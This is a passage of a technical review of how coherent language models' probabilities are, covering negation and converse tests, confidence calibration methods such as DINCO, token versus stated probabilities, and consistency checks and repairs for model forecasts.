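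The negated question has many correct answers, so the model needn't give "Madrid" any particular probability as an answer to it. But suppose, as with Jane Austen's novels, that the model in effect draws a possible world according to its credences and gives an answer that is correct in that world. It can then answer "Madrid" to the original question only in worlds where Madrid is the capital, and to the negated question only in worlds where it isn't, so the probabilities of those two answers can't add up to more than 1. The higher the model's credence that Madrid is the capital, the less often it should answer "Madrid" to the negated question.

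Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, found that models repeated an answer more often when its tokens had been more probable. Inside the models, the word "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as Paris, but this effect can be too weak to displace a strongly supported answer. The pattern suggests that probabilities estimated from samples would conflict too, although a model may also treat "not" as a typo.

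### Generating an answer and judging it

Yes/no versions of open questions have produced similar contradictions. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models' judgments of answers were consistent with the answers they had generated. A model that labeled every answer correct would always be consistent if asked only for correct answers, so the arithmetic task asked for one correct and one incorrect answer and had the model judge them. For trivia, the model chose between its own correct and misleading answers, shown in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 75.6% of the time in arithmetic, 95.3% in trivia and 75.8% on average across five tasks, where guessing would give about 50%. Training Alpaca,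 a 30-billion-parameter model, on its own answers and judgments that were consistent raised its average consistency from 60% to over 90%.

Coherent probabilities can produce this kind of inconsistency. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, a model that always gives its best guess may answer "1869" with a credence of only 0.4, and then deny that the canal opened in 1869. Questions with several correct answers also cause mismatches. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. A perfect judge would accept all seven, but the probabilities of the sampled answers must sum to 1.

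Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, turn such conflicts into a better confidence estimate. They suspect that a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever claim it sees. It might give 60% to an actor having been born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. Their method, DINCO, has the model generate rival answers and rate each one in a separate prompt. If the main answer has a rating of $q_0$ and the rivals have ratings $q_k$, the normalized rating is

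$$\frac{q_0}{\max\left(1,\;q_0+\sum_k w_kq_k\right)}.$$

The weights $w_k$ reduce the influence of rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. DINCO then averages the normalized rating with the share of sampled replies that agree with the main answer. Suppose the main answer has a rating of 0.9, and three fully distinct rivals have 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The total is 2.5, so the normalized rating is 0.36. If four of five samples agree with the main answer, DINCO's estimate is the average of 0.36 and 0.80, or 0.58.

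Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the term "verbalized confidence" for both the numbers a model states and the probability it gives the token "yes". In the results below, the ratings are token probabilities. The error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

| Method | Error, Qwen3 8B on trivia | Error, GPT-4.1 on harder factual questions |
|---|---|---|
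| Rating of the answer alone | 0.240 | 0.547 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.220 |
| Normalized rating | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.089 |

DINCO wasn't always best. For the smallest Qwen model, its error was 0.177, against 0.084 for the normalized rating alone.

DINCO used ten calls, five for rival answers and five for samples, and was better calibrated than agreement among 100 samples, which took 7.6 times as much computation. Extra samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives an answer, counting answers with the same meaning together, but they don't help when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 will appear in about 90 of 100 samples.

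The separate ratings reveal doubt that may not show up in the samples. On 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each, the total rating often exceeded 1 and was higher on average when Qwen's answer was wrong. Cluster masses can't show this excess, since they always add up to 1. The most probable generated answer was also the highest-rated one on only 592 of the questions, so the two readouts often favour different answers, though this count doesn't measure how much probability separates them. Normalizing prevents the ratings for one question from adding up to much more than 1, but it doesn't make them agree with the answers to linked questions, such as whether the actor was born before 1985.

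### A protocol for negation and converse pairs

To measure the missing cluster masses, researchers should sample every reply at temperature 1 in a new conversation, because a lower temperature can make a coherent model fail. The model should reason before answering in every prompt or in none. For each question, researchers should collect 100 usable replies in two batches of 50 and report the number of refusals. They should choose questions on which the model's answers vary.

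For a negation pair, ask "Is it true that the Suez Canal opened before 1865?" and "Is it true that the Suez Canal did not open before 1865?" Avoid leading forms such as "Is it not correct that...?", which *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also warns about. Suppose the counts are these:

| Replies | "Yes" to statement | "Yes" to negation | Residual |
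|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 14 | 30 | −0.12 |
| Second 50 | 10 | 28 | −0.24 |
| All 100 | 24 | 58 | −0.18 |

The masses of 0.24 and 0.58 fall short of 1 by 0.18, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.09. The standard error of the residual is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times0.76}{100}+\frac{0.58\times0.42}{100}}\approx0.065,$$

so its 95% interval is about −0.31 to −0.05, and noise alone is an unlikely explanation. To summarize many pairs, multiply the two batches' residuals for each pair, here 0.12 × 0.24 = 0.029, and average the products. This estimates the mean squared residual without the inflation that noise causes, because the errors in the two batches are independent.

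One converse pair starts with the question "Who was the fourteenth president of the United States?" The correct answer is Franklin Pierce. The second question, "Which number president was he?", is then asked about every name that appears in the replies. Each of the three men below held the office once, so each has exactly one number.

| Name | Mass in the original question | Mass of "fourteenth" when asked about him | Difference |
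|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin Pierce | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| James Buchanan | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Millard Fillmore | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Each row should have the same mass in both columns. Pierce's difference of 0.19 has a standard error of 0.07. The second column also tests coherence by itself. If the model considers no other candidates, the column should add up to 1, because someone was the fourteenth president. It falls short by 0.33, more than five standard errors. Because the test uses every name, it doesn't depend on which answer is correct or which cluster was largest.

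The third format is a yes/no question, "Was Franklin Pierce the fourteenth president?" If 88 of 100 replies are "yes", the estimated probabilities of the same proposition in the three formats are 0.71, 0.52 and 0.88. A bettor who buys half a ticket at 0.52 and sells half at 0.88 is sure to gain 0.18. Repeating all three questions in a second wording would show whether rewording alone changes the probabilities by as much.

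## Token probabilities for yes and no

Cluster masses are missing for negation pairs, and token probabilities are the closest available substitute. When a model replies in one word without reasoning, cluster mass at temperature 1 is an estimate of the token probability, with added sampling noise.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li and colleagues ran the most careful test of these probabilities. They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether one sentence proves another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from a study support answering "yes" to a medical question, support answering "no" or are inconclusive.

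Each item had ten questions. Nine were yes/no questions, three for each label X: whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. The tenth was which label applies. Every prompt repeated the definitions and the statement that exactly one label applies, so all ten answers should fit one distribution over the three labels, whichever label is right.

Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the questions with reasoning off. They recorded its token probability for "yes" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no", and in separate requests they had it write a probability for each. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe has not published how Jev computes them, so they can't be classed with any of the three readouts. The table covers 480 negation pairs.

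| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gap between the pair's sum and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average signed gap | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" above 0.5 for both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "yes" below 0.5 for both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The noise floor, estimated from repeated requests, was only about 0.013 for Jev and 0.006 for Qwen's token probabilities, so noise explains little of either result.

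### Opposite errors from one model

Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When the same model wrote down its probabilities for the same questions, the more common contradiction was "yes" to both, in 47 pairs. If Qwen has a single set of credences, coherent or not, at least one of the two readouts measures them inaccurately. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the readout.

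They also identified which questions cause the trouble, without using the correct labels. The probabilities of an item's three labels must add up to 1, so they average 1/3, and the probabilities that each label does *not* apply must average 2/3. The table shows the actual averages, calculated from the published deviations from these targets.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, verbalized confidence |
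|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev gives single labels too much probability, so its three answers for an item add up to 1.14 on average. Qwen's token probabilities add up to only 0.71. They are too low for every form of question, and lowest relative to the target for "either Y or Z". That form doesn't contain the word "not", so trouble with "not" isn't the main cause of the low probabilities.

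A general lean towards "no" could have much the same effect. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 in X and 0.7 in "not X", but a habit of wording divides its odds of saying "yes" by five. The token probabilities become 0.08 and 0.32, which are both below 0.5 and sum to 0.40, even though the underlying credences are coherent. Qwen's lean is very unlikely to be uniform, however, because its average gap was 0.477 for the label "entailment" but only 0.105 for "contradiction" and 0.114 for "negative".

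Qwen's written probabilities fail differently because they saturate. All 960 took one of eight values, and 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95. A pair of 0.95 and 0.05 is perfectly coherent, but a pair of 0.95s has a gap of 0.90. As a result, large gaps were rarer in Qwen's written answers than in Jev's, though the average gap was about twice as big.

### Confidence, double negatives and wording

Jev might look coherent just because it is confident, since a system that gives answers near 0 or 1 has little room to violate the negation rule. Li and colleagues checked this on the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's token readout gave the unnegated statement nearly the same probability. Jev's average gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so the difference was as large as before.

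A model might misread "not contradiction" because it is a kind of double negative. When Li and colleagues left out the two labels that mean falsity, Jev's gap fell to 0.057, but Qwen's rose to 0.385. "Yes" and "no" together typically had about 97% of the next-token probability, though their share was often lower for "either Y or Z".

Jev's gaps were larger when its probability for the statement was close to 0.5. They averaged 0.142 when the probability was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's token readout had similar gaps in both groups, averaging 0.296 and 0.272. A lean towards "no" might explain this too, because it can turn an uncertain credence into an answer that looks confident. In the invented case above, a credence of 0.3 produces an answer of 0.08.

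The study tested only one language model, without reasoning, and used a single wording for each question. Without paraphrases, we can't separate the effect of negation from the effect of any change in wording. But "not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing here, so comparing their probabilities gives some indication. Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its negation gap, so sensitivity to wording could account for most of Jev's incoherence. For Qwen's token probabilities, the difference was 0.106, much less than the negation gap of 0.293.

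A system could also pass every check by giving each single label a probability of 1/3 and each complement 2/3, but neither system did this. The label with the highest probability matched the reference label for 63.8% of items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen's token readout, compared with a third for random guessing.

### Next words instead of answers

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of model families in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They tested 12 pretrained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They measured the probability of the next word in sentences such as "A golden retriever is a ..." and "A golden retriever is not a ...", instead of asking the models questions.

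Such a probability can be small even when the word makes a true sentence, because many other words would also fit. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply the odds by the effective number of plausible next words, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the likeliest ones:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=e^{H}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, a small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". With about 53 and 61 plausible words, the formula turns these into 0.23 and 0.002. (The paper prints 0.58 and 0.001, which don't follow from those inputs, but the contrast is similar.)

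Let $a$ be the rescaled probability of a word in the plain sentence and $b$ its rescaled probability in the negated one. Exactly one of the sentences should accept the word. If the two events are independent, the probability of that is

$$a(1-b)+b(1-a)=\tfrac12-2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right).$$

A pair counts as consistent only when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of 0.5. The 12 models were consistent on 15.9% to 23.1% of pairs, and larger models were not clearly more consistent. By the same standard, Qwen3.8-27B's yes/no token probabilities were consistent on 58% of pairs in Li and colleagues' test.

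These low rates are weak evidence about credences. Even if a model is certain that golden retrievers are dogs, "dog" may be a sensible next word after "A golden retriever is not a", because the sentence could continue "dog that likes to be alone". The results also depend on the formula used to rescale the probabilities. The largest Gemma model's probabilities satisfied the rule that a city can't be in two countries on about a fifth of examples with one formula and on 59.4% with another, although negation scores stayed poor throughout.

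Larger models did worse on entailment. "A golden retriever is a dog" entails that it is a mammal, so "mammal" should have at least the probability of "dog". Gemma's consistency on this rule fell from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion, because the larger models put more probability on the specific word and less on the general one. This would be incoherent if the probabilities were credences, but it can happen if they reflect word choice. "Dog" and "mammal" are alternatives for the same place in the sentence, and someone who knows that both are true will usually write "dog". Rescaling can't correct this, since it multiplies the odds of both words by the same number. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

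### Training on authors who disagree

The earlier paper *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) removed such ambiguities by using an invented language. Its sentences describe the order of 200 objects using two relations, R and S. "aRb" means that *a* comes before *b*, and "aSb" means that *a* comes after *b*. Betz and Richardson trained 60 small models from scratch, each on 100,000 texts by 15 simulated authors. Each simulated author was consistent but partly disagreed with the others. To find a model's credence in "aRb", Betz and Richardson hid the middle letter and took the probability the model assigned to R.

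The credences were incoherent after this training. Then each model generated texts from its strongest beliefs and trained on them, for 300 rounds, and its coherence improved markedly. The negation test in this language is easy, because R and S compete for one gap in one prompt, and their probabilities add up to nearly 1 as soon as the model has learned that nothing else fits there. Two other tests are more demanding. "aRb" and "bSa" mean the same thing but need separate prompts, and the product rule must give the same result whichever statement comes first:

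$$P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$$

An earlier paper on the same language, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, attributes the inconsistency to models combining the views of their training texts' authors by majority vote on each sentence. If three authors put three objects in the orders *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, two of the three hold that *a* comes before *b*, two that *b* comes before *c*, and two that *c* comes before *a*. A model that accepts each majority view ends up with a circular order. But its *probabilities* of 2/3 for these views are coherent, since they follow from giving each author's order a probability of 1/3. Majority voting therefore explains why a model's best guesses contradict each other, but doesn't by itself explain incoherent probabilities.

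Dragonevskiy proves that a link between opinion and style is enough to make a model's probabilities conflict. Suppose half the writers affirm a claim and half deny it, and 80% of the formal texts affirm it while 80% of the informal ones deny it. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A bettor who sells half a ticket on the claim at 0.8 and buys half at 0.2 gains 0.30 whether or not the claim is true. More text or a larger model won't remove the conflict, because both numbers correctly predict what people write. The conflict is a fault only when a user treats the formal and informal versions as the same question, whose answer can't depend on style.

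### A proof about strings

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that errors with negation are unavoidable for any model that works with a distribution over strings. Let $\mu$ be that distribution, $\phi$ a sentence and $\neg\phi$ its negation. If any other string has a positive probability, then

$$\mu(\phi)+\mu(\neg\phi)<1.$$

Any rational probabilities for the two sentences add up to exactly 1, so $\mu$ can't match them. Asher and Bhar make a similar argument about logical truths. Every logical truth should have probability 1, but a distribution over strings can't give probability 1 to more than one of them. They use the term "strong hallucination" for an output that no reasonable degree of belief could support, and conclude that models must produce such outputs.

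The arithmetic is correct, but its implications are limited. The probabilities of "The canal opened in 1869" and "The canal did not open in 1869" sum to less than 1 because the model could also continue the text in other ways, such as by changing the subject. The shortfall is the probability that it writes something else. This can be tiny, whereas Asher and Bhar's definition requires a significant departure from rational belief. Dividing each probability by the sum of the two removes the shortfall, and yes/no readouts do the same with "yes" and "no".

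The proof also concerns two sentences within one distribution. In a negation test, the probabilities of "yes" to the statement and "yes" to its negation come from separate prompts, so their sum can be anything from 0 to 2. The proof doesn't rule out a sum of 1, and it doesn't explain sums above 1, such as Jev's.

Asher and Bhar's first experiment supports the same conclusion. They gave models a context saying that there was or wasn't a car of some colour, then asked whether there was one. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, answered perfectly after training on question answering. Asher and Bhar suggest that the models treated the task as a choice between two exclusive and exhaustive options. Their theorem is best read as a reason not to use the probability of a whole sentence as a credence.

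Their remedy is to compute the probability of a negated sentence as one minus that of the plain sentence, without running the model on the negation. Before this, RoBERTa chose the same word with and without "not" in 32 of 51 fill-in-the-blank prompts. For instance, it predicted that a teacher most likely teaches at a "school" and most likely does *not* teach at a "school". The remedy reduced this to zero, but only because it reverses the ranking of the model's top five words. Better evidence comes from inference problems with negation, where similar rules raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 43% to 72% on one set and from 71% to 80% on another.

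### Passing the test by answering "no"

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave models a set of premises and asked whether they entail a claim, and then whether they entail its negation. These two questions aren't negations of each other, because consistent premises can't entail both the claim and its negation but may entail neither. The token probabilities of the two "yes" answers can therefore add up to less than 1. Only the excess over 1 counts as a violation, so a model can avoid every violation by always answering "no".

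One model nearly did so. The table covers 204 logic problems from the FOLIO collection. A claim counts as decided if one "yes" has a probability of at least 0.60 and is at least 0.10 higher than the other.

| Model | Average sum | Average excess over 1 | Problems with any excess | Problems decided | Correct when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 6.4% | 7.4% | 80.0% |
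| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 46.1% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 78.9% | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 100% | 79.4% | 34.6% |

The larger Qwen model has by far the lowest excess, but it decided only 15 of the 204 problems. Mohammad and Hasan describe this as abstaining, but caution doesn't justify it, because the premises settle the claim in 142 of the problems. The model left 92% of the false claims undecided, close to the 97% it left undecided when the premises leave the claim open. A perfect reasoner would have a sum of 1 on the 142 settled problems and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.70. A model can come close to that average and still make many errors on single problems. The smaller Qwen model averages 0.674, yet nearly half its problems show an excess.

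Mohammad and Hasan present their results as a trade-off between coherence and commitment, which they measure by the sum of the two "yes" probabilities. Part of this trade-off is built into the formula, since a sum below 1 can't violate coherence by exceeding 1. A model could still be fully committed and fully coherent by giving one "yes" a probability of 1 and the other 0 on every settled problem, but none of these small models did.

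Researchers can fix this by using pairs of statements in which one must be true. If a model answers "no" to both, its "yes" probabilities then sum to nearly 0, which counts as a large violation, as it did for Qwen in Li and colleagues' test.

### Correcting and training the probabilities

Dragonevskiy's experiments in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, where he proved the result about style, also use token probabilities. He divides the probability of an affirmative first token ("yes" for questions in Russian, "true" for questions in English) by the total probability of the possible answers. He warns that this measure can fail without notice. In one run, a Cyrillic letter labeling an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. He noticed only because the results then differed between formats.

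*Projection* removes incoherence by replacing a model's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Dragonevskiy applied it to 206 sets of linked statements about real facts, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on negation sets but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on paraphrase sets.

The arithmetic of the two cases suggests why. If a true statement has a probability of 0.45 and its negation has 0.25, the nearest coherent pair is 0.60 and 0.40. Before projection the model rejects both statements, and afterwards it accepts the true one. The result depends only on which of the original probabilities was higher, so a bias towards "no" that lowers both equally cancels out. With paraphrases, projection averages the probabilities, so a shared bias remains. If two wordings of a true statement have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, both become 0.35, and the model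 now rejects the wording it had correctly accepted.

A drop in accuracy is consistent with the theorem that a coherent alternative always has a better Brier score. In the paraphrase example, the score improves from 0.97 to 0.845 while the number of correct answers drops from one to none. The 3.3-point loss on paraphrases may also be noise, since the model's accuracy was already near chance and, with only 412 statements in all, each accuracy has a standard error of at least 2.5 points.

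Correcting labels instead of probabilities has helped much stronger models. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* describes a method that makes a model's labels for a claim and its negation consistent, and asks extra yes/no questions where needed. The method raised accuracy on FOLIO problems by 4.4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra questions may account for some of that gain.

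Dragonevskiy also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to be coherent, by penalizing it for the arbitrage profit on negation pairs and on the same statement in two formats. Matta and colleagues train with a similar penalty. In Dragonevskiy's first attempt, the median profit on negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. A collapsed model either gave everything a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

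He then added a term that rewards accurate probabilities on statements with known answers. In the table, profits are per unit staked, and the trained columns are averages over ten runs.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with the penalty and the accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, negation pairs | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit, two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
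| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.848 |

Training on facts alone made the model far more accurate. It lowered the negation profit to 0.118 but left the format profit at 0.137, so the betting penalty was needed for agreement between formats. The effect of the penalty also carried over to a negation phrase absent from training. On that phrase, the profit in a second model, Phi-3.5, was 0.005 with the penalty and 0.126 without it. The method was less stable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts. Four further runs with other settings avoided this collapse.

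Dragonevskiy measured coherence before any training. Within one format, the median profit over paraphrases, conjunctions, negations and chains of comparisons was 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The lower median does not establish that coherence improves with size, because a median can hide failures confined to one kind of question. For example, a model that answers "yes" to everything with complete certainty passes the tests of paraphrase, conjunction and chains, and fails only on negation. The 7-billion-parameter model's median profit was zero on capital cities but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair.

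To measure how much of the coherence comes from sheer confidence, he computes

$$1-\frac{H(p)}{H(0.5)},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability $p$. The result is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1 for complete certainty. The 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The 7-billion-parameter model was close to 1 on almost every type of question, and about nine in ten of its answers had a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. Some of the questions were about invented people and things, where no model can know the answer and 0.5 is the honest reply. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, was much less confident about these than about real facts, so the empty certainty may come from how the Qwen models were trained and not from size alone.

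## Stated probabilities for linked events

Any text model can write down a probability, so researchers can test verbalized confidence even on commercial models that hide their token probabilities. They can also test it on events that haven't happened yet, because checking coherence doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In the test by Li and colleagues, the sum of Qwen's written probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. For other models, the difference has ranged from less than 0.0001 to 0.24, depending on the questions and how researchers asked them.

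### Early tests and a repair

In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one-sentence forecasting questions. The answers failed simple checks such as negation, according to *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024).

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found a pattern in such errors. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025, and about combinations of each pair. They then put the answers into expressions that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities, including these two:

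$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

The first expression adds two terms and subtracts two, and its average was near zero. The second adds two and subtracts one, and its average was above zero. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the larger the error. People's judgments show the same pattern. Larger models made smaller errors.

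A pull towards 0.5 would explain the pattern. In a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines $N$ cases and mixes the count with a prior worth $\beta$ cases on each side. An event with an underlying probability $\theta$ then gets an average judgment of

$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, this is $0.8\,\theta+0.1$. Suppose $A$ has an underlying probability of 0.5, "$B$ and not $A$" has 0.2, and "$A$ or $B$" has 0.7. The judgments are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so the second expression comes to 0.10. But a statement and its negation with underlying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 get 0.66 and 0.34, which still add up to 1, so a negation test can't detect this bias. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training on next-word prediction produces a similar bias in models, though they note that a rival theory based on random noise also fits their results.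 A model that always wrote 0.5 would show the same pattern.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested negation and entailment with 517 uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim came with its negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They tested seven models, up to GPT-4o, and averaged five stated percentages for each claim. On average across the models, the percentages for a claim and its negation added up to a total more than five points away from 100 in 86% of pairs, and more than 15 points away in 64%. The more specific version got a lower probability than the original in only 58% of pairs, and the more general version got a higher one in 72%.

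Ties probably account for some of the entailment failures. Freedman and Toni count equal probabilities as a failure, and models favour round numbers. When Freedman and Toni replaced GPT-4o-mini's written number with an average of its five most likely numbers, weighted by token probability, the model's score rose from 63% to 71% on the more specific claims, but its negation results barely changed.

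Paleka and colleagues used ten checks on questions from prediction markets and news articles. Their bettor trades with a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule, which replaces the cap on total stakes. For a statement with probability $p$ and a negation with probability $q$, the guaranteed gain is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation give a violation score of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give a score of 0.057, although both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10. With capped stakes, the profit would be 0.05 for either pair, so readers can't compare the two kinds of score. By Paleka and colleagues' measure, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, violated the negation rule on more than half of the question pairs.

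Less consistent forecasters were generally less accurate, but the link varied with the rule and the type of question. Violations of the product rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score (higher is worse) on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For violations of the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts. For negation, their program prompts the model for the probability of an event and of its negation, then replaces the first answer with a compromise between the probabilities that the two answers imply for the event. Later rounds repeat this on the repaired answers. The table shows the share of violations for GPT-4o-mini on news questions before and after four rounds.

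| | Before | Repaired on negation | Repaired on the law of total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 18% |
| Limits on "$A$ and $B$" | 20% | 65% | 5% |
| Sum rule for "and" and "or" | 38% | 66% | 35% |
| Product rule | 88% | 96% | 87% |
| Average gain, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.173 |

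The negation repair made the forecasts less consistent overall and less accurate. It adjusts each probability without regard to the others, so it can break rules that held before. Suppose a model gives "$A$ and $B$" a probability of 0.10 and its negation 0.60, and gives $A$ 0.15 and "not $A$" 0.85. The repair leaves $A$ at 0.15 but raises "$A$ and $B$" to 0.21, which makes the conjunction more probable than $A$.

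Repairing forecasts to fit the law of total probability did better on most checks. It also reduced the average size of negation violations, though small ones became more common. Paleka and colleagues don't regard the gain in accuracy as reliable. Applying all ten checks at once takes 49 requests per question for one round, and they estimate that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

### Fourteen events about one stock

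Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the linked questions, which can introduce logical mistakes. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this problem by asking about ranges of a number. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return on the same scale. The return must fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1. Any selection of these ranges is an event, and excluding the empty and complete selections leaves $2^4-2=14$ events. The sample covered 100 stock-days between August and December 2025. They asked each question in a separate session, and the model replied with a probability to four decimal places.

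None of the 15 models was fully coherent. The average arbitrage profit, which a linear programme computes from all 14 answers, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of the 14 by about 0.20 on average. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, far less than GPT-OSS-120B's average. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days.

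The more coherent models were also more accurate. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit but only 32 in Brier score.

Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because incoherence worsens the Brier score. Replacing the 14 answers with the nearest coherent set, at distance $d$, always reduces the average squared error by at least $d^2/14$, whatever the stock does. For Mistral this minimum reduction is about 0.003, roughly a seventh of the range between the best and worst Brier scores. Some of the newer models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would improve their accuracy.

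Andrews and Sarkar ran their other experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. When they added questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, the profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events that differ only in how closely the events are linked. The dispersed sets contain four events about one stock and four joint events that don't add up to any of them. In the linked sets, the four joint events make up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities must add up to its probability. The profit was 0.0010 higher on the linked sets for two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a version with one stock on two days. But the linked sets also give the bettor one more equation to exploit, so the higher profit doesn't show that the model is worse at answering linked questions.

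Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person asking, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised the profit significantly, and some raised it about tenfold. The largest increases came from two notes, one saying that the person felt optimistic and the other that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%.

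A slight pull towards the suggested number would be enough. Suppose a model would give an event 0.30 and its complement 0.70 without the note, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, and the profit on this pair is 0.02, ten times the model's usual average. The note applies to whichever event the question names, so it raises an event's probability without lowering its complement's. Optimism about the stock could reasonably change a forecast, but a coherent forecaster would raise the chance of a gain and lower the chance of a loss by the same amount.

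Useful information didn't always help either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but telling it to count those returns itself and then apply its judgment raised the profit considerably. This may be because the model counts afresh in every session and can reach different totals for different questions. Adding a news headline about the company also raised the profit.

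Randomness explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number in all five repetitions for 95% of questions, so averaging the five answers reduced the profit only modestly.

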